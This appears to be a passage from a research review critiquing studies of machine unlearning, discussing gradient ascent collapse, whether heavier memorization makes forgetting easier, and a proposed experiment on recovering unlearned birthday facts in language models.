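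Chang and Khanna also say that gradient ascent without a retain term tends to stagnate when the forget examples are similar. In language models, however, it ruins the whole model within tens of steps. A slow start followed by rapid growth would be compatible with their theory, and the G-effect under gradient ascent did stay near zero before plunging between steps 20 and 40. But the theory covers only small displacements, so it can't describe what happens after that.

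Their most surprising conclusion is that networks forget more easily when they have memorized more. In a two-layer network trained on a shared signal plus random noise, memorized noise gives each example its own direction, which lowers coherence. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the images before training a ResNet-18. After 450 unlearning steps, the forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a middle amount and 5.6 with the most. The difference between the first two is well within their spread. Uniform guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so at 5.6 the network was confidently wrong, which is poor evidence of removal.

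This conflicts with Liang and Li's plot, where forgetting got harder while the network was memorizing and easier only after it grokked. One study produced memorization by adding noise to the images and the other by training for longer, and neither used a language model for this comparison.

Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference left far fewer fine-tuned birthdays recoverable than pretrained facts, which is the closest thing to a test. Random birthdays can only be memorized, so the result favors Chang and Khanna. But the model had also learned the birthdays more recently, and in far fewer contexts, than the pretrained facts. Researchers could separate these factors by teaching a model two sets of birthdays for the same number of steps, one in a single repeated sentence and the other in hundreds of varied passages, and then unlearning both with the same loss and optimizer. If the second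 set were easier to recover by retraining on separate birthdays, the way the model had stored the facts would be responsible.
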